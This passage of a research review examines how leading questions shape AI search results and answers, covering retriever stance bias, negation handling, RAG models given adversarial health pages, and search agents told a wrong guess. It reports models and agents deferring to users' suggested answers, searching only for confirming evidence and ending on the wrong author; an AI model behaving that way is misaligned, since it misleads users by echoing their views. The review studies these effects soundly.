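The two columns are almost the same, and strengthening did not clearly outnumber weakening and switching combined in either group. But each group had fewer than 100 people, so the results don't rule out that the chatbot strengthens attitudes in up to about 9 percentage points more people than web search does. Chatbot users listed about as many new arguments afterwards as web search users (2.77 compared with 2.58) and justified their opinions equally well, although they spent longer on the task (479 seconds compared with 329). About 70% of participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, mostly in South Africa, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied Americans. The topics were familiar, which may have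 made participants less likely to change their minds.

### AI answers on a newspaper's website

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment on *The Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024, which included 37,561 readers who used the site's search. Unlike laboratory tasks, the experiment could show what people read when nobody has asked them to search. Some readers saw only the usual results, while others also saw, above those results, an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

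Lee and colleagues found that AI answers broadened the range of topics that readers encountered. The "effective number of topics", which is higher when a person's reading is spread more evenly across topics, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. Readers also had more topics in common with one another. The increase for individual readers depends on counting every displayed answer as read. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, the range did not differ significantly.

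This is good evidence that AI search does not confine people to a few subjects, but answers on many subjects can all favour the same viewpoint. Lee and colleagues inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, and did not analyse the viewpoint of the text.

In the experiment, AI answers reduced the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result by 21 percentage points and raised the share followed by another search by 11 points. People searched 29% more often overall. This matters for query framing because, as in the laboratory, readers made fewer choices among links and more choices through the words they typed.

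### Results pages combined with podcasts

In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how using two formats in succession affects people's attitudes. They showed 483 people in the US a search engine results page (SERP) with a short AI overview and played them an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, in one order or the other. The content favoured one side, favoured the other or was balanced. Participants rated their attitude at the start, between the two formats and at the end.

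The paper's analysis does not support its main claim that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more. The reported effect of order is small (*d* = −0.10) and applies to attitudes before anyone had seen or heard anything. Order made no significant overall difference to how much attitudes changed after either format. The two groups probably began with slightly different opinions.

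Compared with balanced content, a favourable podcast heard first raised people's ratings by an extra 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, and an unfavourable podcast heard second lowered them by an extra 0.51. None of the slanted results pages had a reliable effect. Two of the eight comparisons were significant, so the findings need repeating, but the design may explain the difference between podcasts and results pages. Wang and colleagues slanted the results pages only by changing the order, so every page still contained five results from each side. For the slanted podcasts, they told the AI to focus on sources from one side. In Pogacar and colleagues' health experiment, the mix of stances also seemed to matter more than the ranking.

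Two-thirds of participants received slanted content, but only about a quarter held their original attitude more strongly afterward. About a third weakened their attitude or switched sides, and the rest did not change. But Wang and colleagues chose the material without regard to what each person believed, and participants typed no queries, so the slant was as likely to oppose their views as to support them.

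## Whether retrievers favour documents that agree with the question

In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, chatbot users asked more leading questions than web searchers did, but the paper did not report whether those questions brought back more one-sided documents, which depends on how the retriever scores text. Other researchers have tested retrievers alone, without human users, by giving them queries or documents that differ in a single respect.

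### Two ways of scoring text

Keyword retrieval gives a document points for each word it shares with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives more points for rare words than for common ones, adds less for each repetition of a word, and marks down long documents. It ignores word order.

Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the retriever looks for documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

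cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

It reaches 1 when the two directions are identical.

In this invented example, Ruth types "nuclear energy is safe". A document earns 3 points for containing "nuclear", 2.5 for "safe", 2 for "energy" and none for "is", because that word is so common. The query and each document also have a vector of just two numbers, one for how much the text concerns nuclear energy and one for how favourable it is to nuclear energy. The query's vector is (3, 1).

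| Passage | Keyword score | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nuclear energy is safe for nearby towns" | 7.5 | (3, 1) | 1.00 |
| "Nuclear energy is dangerous for nearby towns" | 5.0 | (3, −1) | 0.80 |
| "Nuclear energy is not safe for nearby towns" | 7.5 | (3, 0.8) | 0.998 |

The "dangerous" passage has a similarity of (3 × 3 − 1 × 1) ÷ (√10 × √10), or 0.80, so both methods rank it below the passage that agrees with Ruth. But the "not safe" passage ties with the agreeing one on keywords, and it nearly ties on similarity because the example assumes that "not" hardly changes the vector.

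Real vectors are much longer. Those in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) have 768 or 4,096 numbers. None is labelled "topic" or "stance", so only testing can show how much stance affects the score.

Many systems then pass the best matches to a reranker, a model that processes the query and a document together. Rerankers can detect finer differences in wording, but they are too slow to run on a whole collection.

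### Two opposed predictions

Developers usually train dense retrievers on questions paired with passages that answer them. Training moves each question's vector closer to the vector of its own passage and further from those of other passages. A retriever trained this way should give high scores to text that resembles the expected answer. The expected answer to "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" is a list of dangers, so the retriever will probably favour documents that agree with the question's premise.

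Retrievers may not favour documents that agree with the question if they barely distinguish a statement from its negation. If "X is safe" and "X is not safe" have almost the same vector, a query that states one should find documents that support either. The mix of views in the results would then depend more on the collection than on which side the user took.

### What happens to the word "not"

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested retrievers on 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that were nearly identical except for a negation. In one pair, the first paragraph said that steel had replaced nickel coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second said that steel had replaced them there too. For each paragraph, crowd workers wrote a question that only that paragraph could answer. A retriever passed a pair if it ranked the right paragraph first for both questions, and guessing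 would pass 25% of the time.

No dense retriever that compares single vectors passed more than 12% of the pairs. These retrievers did worse than guessing because they tended to rank the same paragraph first for both questions, which made one answer wrong. This supports the prediction that negation blurs stance. The best reranker passed 50.6%, while three people who each judged a sample of ten pairs made no mistakes. A basic keyword method passed only 2%, but Weller and colleagues had told the question writers to avoid words that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, so the method had almost nothing to match.

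Newer models do better. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues found that the best dense retriever passed 39.0% of pairs and OpenAI's larger embedding model passed 22.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a reranker, passed 77.3%. An assistant that reranks results with a strong language model may therefore distinguish "safe" from "not safe" even if its first search does not. That could help it discard passages that mean the opposite of what they seem to, but it could also make it better at choosing passages that agree with a leading question.

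Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, used a language model to rewrite documents so that each contradicted one of its original claims. They made about 63,000 pairs of original and rewritten documents. For each retriever, they compared the two versions' scores on the same query only when both ranked in the top 1,000, which left 29,000 to 47,000 pairs. Among pairs with very small edits, BM25 scored the original higher 84% of the time, while two recent dense retrievers did so 58% and 56% of the time, close to chance.

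Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 is better than dense retrievers at telling a document from its contradiction, but BM25 does not process meaning. Adding "not" makes a document slightly longer, which lowers its BM25 score, and other edits may remove a word that the query contains. The queries also came from an existing benchmark and were not written to favour either version, so an even-handed retriever should score both equally. The result shows that dense retrievers' scores barely change when a small edit reverses a document's meaning, but it does not show how they rank documents when the query is worded to favour one side.

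Explicitly asking a retriever for one side of an argument has only a limited effect. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave dense retrievers a claim and an instruction to find arguments either supporting or attacking it. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. If the collection had equal numbers on each side, a model that ignored the instruction would have an error rate of about 50%. Adding a standard reranker lowered the error rate only to 38.5%.

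Further training on pairs of opposed arguments cut the error to 2%, so a model can learn to represent stance in its vectors. But the retrained model also returned more arguments that took the requested side on the wrong topic. On one test set, their share rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

### Searching for the expected answer

Changing the answer in a sentence affects a dense retriever's score much more than adding "not" does. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg compared the scores of sentences that give different answers to the same question. For "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", one sentence gave India and the other Bulgaria. The two sentences have the same form, so a retriever that only matched statements about Roy's citizenship would score them equally.

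Avigad and colleagues also measured which answer was more probable under each retriever's underlying language model, by comparing the probabilities it gave "India" and "Bulgaria" as the next word after "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". They tested eight retrievers, each on 1,000 questions where the true answer was the more probable one. In a harder test, the retrievers ranked a sentence that contained the more probable answer but was about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India", against the sentence about Bulgarian citizenship.

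| Retriever | Preferred the expected answer | Preferred the expected answer even in a sentence about something else |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

A retriever without this bias would score 50% in the first column and 0% in the second. In all eight retrievers, answers that the language model rated as more likely tended to have a larger advantage in the retrieval score (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The newest and largest model in the table has the highest rates, so better language models may make the problem worse.

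Preferring India seems reasonable when Bulgaria is false, so Avigad and colleagues also tested questions with several correct answers, using passages from a real collection. Every retriever still tended to rank the answer its model had learned above equally correct ones. The percentages in the table probably overstate how often this matters in practice, because they come from a test that used template sentences and only included questions where the model already favoured the true answer.

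The bias is towards the answer the model predicts, which may differ from what the user believes. If a model associates nuclear energy with accidents, that association could skew both Ruth's and Karl's results in the same direction. The bias would favour the user's side only if the wording of the question changed which answer the model predicts. A leading question may well do that, but Avigad and colleagues did not vary the wording of their questions.

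### Coverage of contested questions

Chen and Choi varied the wording of questions. They first collected 3,208 contested questions from debates and opinion surveys, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, and listed the main perspectives on each, usually one for and one against. They then counted how often a retriever's top five passages included every perspective. They used a language model to judge whether a passage expressed a perspective. Its labels matched human labels 87.6% of the time, although the human annotators often disagreed with one another.

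| Collection | BM25 | Best dense retriever | Top 100 from several retrievers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.2% | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Large sample of the web | 24.7% | 39.5% | 89.2% |
| Pages found by Google | 21.6% | 35.4% | 81.0% |

The last column shows that the web collections usually contained every perspective, so most of the failures there came from which documents the retriever selected. Wikipedia was often missing at least one perspective.

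Irrelevant passages explain only part of the shortfall. For one set of two-sided questions, 70% of the best retriever's top five passages from the web sample expressed at least one side. If each passage had independently had a 35% chance of supporting and a 35% chance of opposing, both sides would have appeared for about 77% of the questions, but they appeared for 44%. Passages that take the same side must therefore cluster, either because the retriever groups them or because some questions have far more material on one side.

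When the top five documents covered only one side, that side was significantly more often the supporting one, whichever retriever Chen and Choi used. White and Hassan found a similar lean towards "yes" in Bing's results about medical treatments, and the usual wording of yes-or-no questions may help to explain both findings.

To test agreement directly, Chen and Choi replaced the questions with statements of one side or the other. Every retriever returned a more supportive set of Wikipedia passages for the supporting statement than for the opposing one. The other two collections showed the same pattern, except for one retriever that worked poorly on web pages. This is good evidence that retrievers tend to favour documents that agree with the query, because the test ran queries from both sides on the same documents.

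The size of the effect is harder to judge. Chen and Choi measured lean as (*p* − *n*)/*p*, where *p* and *n* are the shares of supporting and opposing passages. If 20% support and 10% oppose, the lean is 0.5, but if the shares are swapped, it is −1. The scale shows the direction of a shift, but the sizes of shifts in opposite directions can't be compared directly.

Their own example also shows a limit of keyword matching. "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and "ChatGPT will do more good than harm" contain the same words, so BM25 gives every document the same score for both. On other questions, where the two statements used different words, BM25 must have favoured documents that agreed with the query. This fits the results on negation, since an opinion affects retrieval most easily when the two sides use different words.

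### Political signals in the query

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured how much retrievers favour documents that share a query's political leaning. They used about 17,000 news articles that AllSides, a media-rating company, had grouped by story and labelled by political leaning, and kept equal numbers from the left and the right. A language model then wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same aspect of the same story. For example, in a pair about the fairness of raising the minimum wage, the left-leaning query was about lifting people out of poverty and the right-leaning one was about job losses.

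Each query's score was the number of right-leaning articles in its top ten results minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by ten. All six retrievers returned results that leaned further towards the query's own side. The average gap in score between right-leaning and left-leaning queries ranged from 0.023 for two of the dense retrievers to 0.045 for OpenAI's, with BM25 at 0.043.

These gaps are statistically reliable but small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so a gap of 0.045 amounts to one such replacement in every four or five pairs of queries. For most pairs, phrasing the query from the other side would hardly have changed the balance of left- and right-leaning articles in the top ten results.

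That seems hard to reconcile with Leung and Urminsky's results for "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", which left people with very different opinions. Query length may explain part of the difference. Tang and colleagues' queries ran to about 140 characters and were full of details about the story, which would make both versions more likely to retrieve the same articles. In "nuclear energy is good", one of the three meaningful words is slanted. The labels also describe an article's general politics, so they could fail to reflect a change in stance on the particular question.

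The tilt also appeared with real questions from two political forums on Reddit, 1,327 by writers classified as liberal and 1,225 by writers classified as conservative. When the comparison included irrelevant articles, the tilt disappeared for BM25 but remained for the dense retrievers. Liberals and conservatives also ask about different subjects, so the Reddit result mixes the effects of slant and topic.

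Tang and colleagues argue that the tilt goes beyond vocabulary, because most of it remained after they adjusted for how typical each query's words were of the left or the right. But BM25, which scores only words, also kept most of its gap in the paired test, which fell from 0.043 to 0.038. The adjustment must therefore have failed to remove much of vocabulary's effect, which could also explain the dense retrievers' remaining gaps. Tang and colleagues also showed that a simple classifier could usually distinguish left-leaning queries from right-leaning ones by their vectors. The retriever therefore has access to information about a query's leaning, but as they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the information causes the tilt.

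Wording can also affect retrieval when it expresses no opinion. When Tang and colleagues rewrote 4,999 health questions with features of African American Language, all six retrievers ranked the doctor's original answer lower. The rewriting introduced some errors, which probably exaggerates the effect, but five of the six retrievers also did significantly worse on real questions in that dialect. An assistant could therefore give some users worse evidence because of how they write, even if their questions don't favour a particular answer.

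### Query rewriting and fan-out

Commercial assistants often rewrite the user's question before passing it to the retriever. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search* illustrates this with a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. The researcher's question is neutral, so the example doesn't show how a leading question would be rewritten.

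Query fan-out, which splits one question into several searches, also starts with a language model. In Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*, Google vice president Robby Stein explains in an interview that the model interprets the question before the system issues the related searches. The system can also use live sources such as Google's shopping and finance data.

According to Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia*, early testers of AI Mode typed queries nearly three times as long as traditional ones. The extra words may include an opinion, but they may also add neutral detail that dilutes the query's slant. Query fan-out can reverse this effect by splitting one long question into several short ones.

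Suppose Karl asks, "Why is nuclear energy too dangerous to rely on?" A system could rewrite this as "safety of nuclear energy compared with other power sources", which would remove most of the slant, much as Bing did with "nuclear energy is good". It could also shorten it to "dangers of nuclear energy", which would keep the slant and drop the rest. With fan-out, the system could search only for topics that support Karl's view, such as reactor accidents, radioactive waste and terrorist attacks, or it could also look for evidence against it by searching for deaths per unit of electricity. But if the system then ranked all the pages against Karl's original question, it might discard the ones this last search added.

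Chen and Choi tested a form of fan-out meant to cover different views. GPT-4 wrote several perspectives on each question, and the system searched for each one and took results from the searches in turn. Coverage of all perspectives improved in six of the eight combinations of retriever and collection, but only modestly. In one of the better cases, it rose from 30.6% to 33.7%. The method works partly because retrievers favour documents that agree with the query. This is also why a leading query can skew the results.

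This depends on the language model writing queries that differ from the user's view. But in Xiao and Yu's tests, one AI agent given a wrong hypothesis repeated its wording in its own searches. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead leave the query unchanged and train the scoring step to resist slanted questions such as "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?"

### A test of rewriting that left out stance

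Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, examined whether rewriting the query reduces four known biases of dense retrievers, which favour documents that are short, share the query's exact words, give the answer early or repeat key names. For each bias, they used 200 pairs of documents that contained the same answer but differed in the feature being tested. They tried five ways of changing the query on six retrievers.

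Having a language model reword the query reduced the average strength of the biases by 54%. Biases were statistically significant in 13 of the 24 combinations of bias and retriever, down from 21. Replacing the query with a hypothetical answer, a method called HyDE, reduced the average strength by only 20%.

However, much of the 54% may not be a real improvement. Goyal and colleagues measured strength with a *t*-statistic, which divides the average difference in scores by a measure of how much the differences vary. If rewriting makes the scores noisier, *t* falls even when the average preference stays the same. They also checked how closely scores followed each feature, and found that simple rewriting made retrievers more sensitive to the position of the answer and to repetition, and slightly more sensitive to exact words.

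A harder test, which used pairs of documents, supports this reading. In each pair, one document had several of the favoured features but no answer, and the other contained the answer among unrelated text. Across three retrievers, the original queries led to the right document at most 2.0% of the time, and simply rewriting the queries raised the best result only to 3.6%. HyDE reached 20.0% on the same retriever, and 26.0% when the model writing its hypothetical answers was first trained on the source document.

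None of the four biases concerns stance. The preference for exact words comes closest, because it can favour documents that repeat a leading word such as "dangerous". But Goyal and colleagues paired documents that gave the same facts in different words, so neither agreed with the query more than the other. They also found that rewriting a query mostly changed its grammar, not its meaning. Such a rewrite might turn "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" into "What are the dangers of nuclear energy?", which is just as one-sided.

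## How models handle a user's suggested answer when evidence is mixed

A leading question can affect an answer twice. It can bias which documents the retriever selects, and it can then influence the language model, which reads the question alongside those documents. For example, a user who writes "my doctor told me this works" has suggested an answer that the model has to weigh against the documents. To measure this second effect, researchers either keep the documents fixed and change only the question, or record each step of a search separately.

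Early work on conflicting documents did not test the effect of the user's opinion. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for yes and one for no, and counted how often its answer sided with each. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a paragraph did not make the model side with it more often, and sometimes had the opposite effect. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question did make the model side with it more often. If newer models also favour text that closely matches the question, a leading question could give documents that support its slant an advantage even after retrieval. But Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and did not vary the slant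 of the question.

### Changing the question but not the documents

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) varied both the question and the documents. Its 27 questions about general treatments came from a collection built for the 2021 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), and its 22 about COVID-19 came from one built for TREC 2020. Human assessors had already labelled web pages on each question as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus, or harmful if they contradicted it. Six models each read one page at a time and answered three versions of the question.

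The neutral version was the plain question, such as "Can dupixent treat eczema?" In the consistent version, the user assumed the right answer, saying a doctor had told them Dupixent can treat eczema and asking how it works. In the inconsistent version, the user assumed the wrong answer, saying they had heard the claim but didn't believe it, and ending with "Right?" For treatments that don't work, the researchers swapped the consistent and inconsistent templates. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify which side each answer took.

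The table shows the share of correct answers to the 27 general health questions. In each cell, the first figure is for users who assumed the right answer and the second is for users who assumed the wrong one.

| Model | No document | Helpful document | Harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% → 66.7% | 97.4% → 93.0% | 50.9% → 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 85.2% → 66.7% | 96.9% → 98.7% | 47.4% → 36.5% |
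| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% → 63.0% | 96.5% → 97.4% | 32.0% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.6% → 51.8% | 98.2% → 84.3% | 53.1% → 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 74.1% → 55.5% | 96.9% → 91.7% | 38.3% → 29.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 81.6% → 59.2% | 95.2% → 89.1% | 44.6% → 26.3% |

The documents affected accuracy much more than the wording of the question did. When the question was neutral, replacing a helpful page with a harmful one lowered accuracy by 55 to 62 points, depending on the model. When the page stayed the same, changing the user's assumption from right to wrong lowered accuracy by an average of about 15 points with harmful pages and 4 to 5 points with helpful ones.

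Without any document, the average loss was about 20 points, so a single helpful page removed most of the framing effect. This is good evidence that retrieval can reduce the influence of a user's slant when it finds the right material. A harmful page removed much less of the effect and made the answers far less accurate. The experiment can't show which kind of page a leading question would have retrieved, because the researchers chose the pages.

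The figures without documents are rough because each comes from only 27 answers. GPT-4.1's fall from 92.5% to 66.7%, for example, means 18 correct answers instead of 25. The other columns are based on 229 helpful and 175 harmful pages, but up to ten of these pages share a question. The published margins of error appear to treat the pages as independent, which understates the uncertainty.

Harmful pages reduced accuracy less on the COVID-19 questions. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 79.4% of the time when the user's suggested answer was right and 67.9% when it was wrong. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models more carefully on this subject because it attracted so much misinformation.

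The paper also states that accuracy was always highest for consistent questions, where the user's suggested answer was right, and lowest for inconsistent ones, where it was wrong. But its results include exceptions, so models do not always lean towards the user's answer. When GPT-5 was given helpful pages about COVID-19, it answered correctly 86.0% of the time if the user was right and 95.8% if the user was wrong.

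The templates also differ in whose opinion they give. In every comparison, one version cites a doctor who supports the treatment, while the other expresses the user's own doubt. Part of the gap could therefore come from models deferring to doctors, which is more defensible than deferring to a user's hunch.

GPT-4.1 also answered questions with one helpful and one misleading document. The most damaging documents were those a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. With one of these alone, GPT-4.1 was right only 1.7% of the time on the general health questions, even when the user had assumed the right answer. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. As in Pogacar and colleagues' experiment with people, the presence of good evidence mattered more than its position.

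In a more realistic test, a reranker picked the ten passages it ranked highest from a mix of real pages and AI-written misinformation, and more than nine in ten were misinformation. GPT-4.1 then answered 17.3% of the general health questions correctly when the user's assumption was right and 4.3% when it was wrong. These percentages match four and one correct answers out of 23, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of framing. When eight of the ten passages were helpful, nearly all the answers were correct, whatever the user assumed.

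### Opposite questions about the same trials

A milder change of wording has a smaller effect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions drawn from 368 Cochrane reviews. Each model read the abstracts of the trials behind a review and answered paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion from the trials.

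Positive and negative wordings of the same question led to matching conclusions 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive version twice, the conclusions matched 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation between answers, and the opposite wording added about four percentage points.

Even those four points may not all reflect agreement with the user. The baseline used only positive questions, so some of the difference would come from the negative questions if they produce more variable answers. The measure also records only whether two answers match, so a model that moved away from the answer suggested by a leading question would get the same score as one that moved toward it.

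Pairs of answers to opposite questions had almost as many cited trials in common as pairs of answers to identical questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in citations was at most 0.04 lower for any model. A reader comparing the two lists of sources would usually have seen little sign of the framing, although the small average difference could hide larger ones in pairs whose answers disagreed.

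The effect was larger in longer conversations, where the simulated user asked about the treatment, reported a friend's experience and online testimonials, suggested a decision, and thanked the model for its advice. The share of matching conclusions fell from 78.4% in the baseline to 70.7% when one user was positive and the other negative. This was a drop of 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for single questions. The gap widened as the conversation went on for most models, but not for GPT-5.1.

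### Suggested answers without retrieval

Models also respond to suggested answers when they have nothing to retrieve, as in Leung and Urminsky's ChatGPT experiment. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, FramingQA, built from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local store has closed, and the model must decide which area of law the question belongs to. The facts stay the same, but the question may name the right answer, a wrong answer or neither.

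Nine open models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions. They were right 55% to 62% of the time when the wording was neutral, 70% to 90% when it favoured the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Every model did better when the wording favoured the right answer, and all but two did worse when it favoured a wrong one. The exceptions, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, did one or two percentage points better than with neutral wording.

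Averages like these can hide inconsistency within a single case. When Kim and colleagues gave credit only if a model answered every multiple-choice version of a case correctly, the best score was 35.2%. On yes-or-no questions, which included negative forms such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", every model scored zero.

FramingQA also separates two ways of suggesting an answer. A question can name the answer ("Is this a consumer question?") or draw attention to facts that point towards it. Accuracy ranged from 27.5% to 61.0% across models when the question named a wrong answer, and from 67.4% to 85.2% when it drew attention to misleading facts. Accuracy in the second case was higher than with neutral wording.

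That result is odd, since misleading facts should not help. The paper's yes-or-no example of such a question still includes the correct category. If the multiple-choice versions did something similar, they would have revealed the answer. The evidence that naming an answer has an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that misleading facts are harmless.

The models also had to answer in at most 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left no room to reason. An assistant that works through the facts first might resist a suggestion better.

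### A wrong guess given to a search agent

A search agent chooses its own queries and decides which results to open, so a user's guess can affect several steps before the model writes anything. Xiao and Yu tested this in 200 small fictional worlds, in which agents had to find facts such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Because the people and works were invented, the models could not answer from memory.

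In each world, three documents supported the right author and three supported a wrong one. Those supporting the right author were first-hand records from the time, while those supporting the wrong author were later accounts, so a careful reader had a reason to prefer the right answer. The agent could make eight moves. In each move, it could either run a search that returned up to three results or open one document. In the main comparison, the user either asked the bare question or added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

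In the table, "opposing evidence" means documents that support the right answer and so contradict the guess. The arrows show the change from no guess to a wrong guess. The last column gives the share of runs that ended with the wrong author, counting only runs in which the agent had opened opposing evidence.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence | Wrong author after opening it |
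|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
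| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no loss, and their small gains could be due to chance.

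### Where the opposing evidence was lost

The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, mostly failed to retrieve the opposing evidence. When the user guessed the wrong author, 79% of Luna's queries contained that author's name, compared with 14% when the user made no guess. The share of Luna's searches that returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. This is the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described, applied to the user's hypothesis. When Sol opened opposing evidence, it never gave the wrong author as its final answer.

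When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-Next retrieved the opposing evidence in 66.0% of runs but opened it in only 25.5%.

With a user's guess in the prompt, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Haiku 4.5 opened opposing evidence nearly as often as without one, but they still did worse. In runs where MiniMax opened a document supporting the right author, it ended with the wrong one 45% of the time, up from 23% without the guess. MiniMax failed mostly at this last step of choosing an answer, but it also opened opposing evidence 7 percentage points less often.

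When users asked for a check of their suggested answer, the six models that lost accuracy did so mostly by giving more wrong answers, rather than by refusing to choose more often.

A correct guess, by contrast, raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points compared with no guess, and Luna gained the most. An agent that searches for whatever the user suggests tends to preserve the user's view, so its accuracy depends on whether the user is right. Confirming a tentative guess might also make a real person more confident in it, but the experiment had no human participants.

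### Looking for contrary evidence and reading both sides

Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions to the system prompt of six models that had received a wrong guess. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was to open at least one source supporting each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with a wrong guess and neither instruction.

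| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opened it | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened contrary evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
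| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence almost eliminated Sol's loss and recovered about two-thirds of Luna's and Qwen's. Telling it to read both sides helped all three less, likely in part because that instruction covers only the candidates an agent has already seen. If every search has returned pages about Maren Corvane, the agent has no pages about other candidates to read.

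GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points without more reading. It was already opening nearly all the opposing evidence it found, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed the documents. The gain was larger than the 21.2 points it had lost when given the wrong guess. GLM-5 had declined to name an author in about a fifth of its runs, with or without the guess, so part of the gain may have come from naming an author more often.

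Under both instructions, MiniMax opened more opposing evidence but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu do not establish why. Its main weakness was in judging between documents that disagreed, which opening more documents does not fix. The extra steps may also have led it to more documents on the wrong side, or given it more chances to abandon a correct answer. The tests show that the same instruction can help some agents and harm others, but they were exploratory and used selected models, so they don't establish which instruction suits which kind of failure.

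*FVA-RAG* (2025) proposes a system that treats its first answer as a draft and always searches for documents that would refute it before replying. The evidence from these six models suggests that this design would help most when the original search missed opposing evidence.

### How far the agent results carry over

The search tool in these fictional worlds ranked documents by keywords, so a query containing the wrong author's name favoured documents that mentioned that name. The researchers also gave the two sides separate vocabularies so that they could tell which side a search favoured. On the real web, a page that corrects a false attribution would normally mention both names, so a search for the false one could find it. Luna's and Sol's losses may therefore be larger than they would be with an ordinary search engine, although dense retrievers also tend to favour documents that agree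 with the query.

A typical document was only 17 or 18 words long, so it had no long arguments or caveats that could change a model's answer. The results page also showed the first nine words of each document, which sometimes revealed the author it supported. An agent may therefore have seen a document's claim without opening it.

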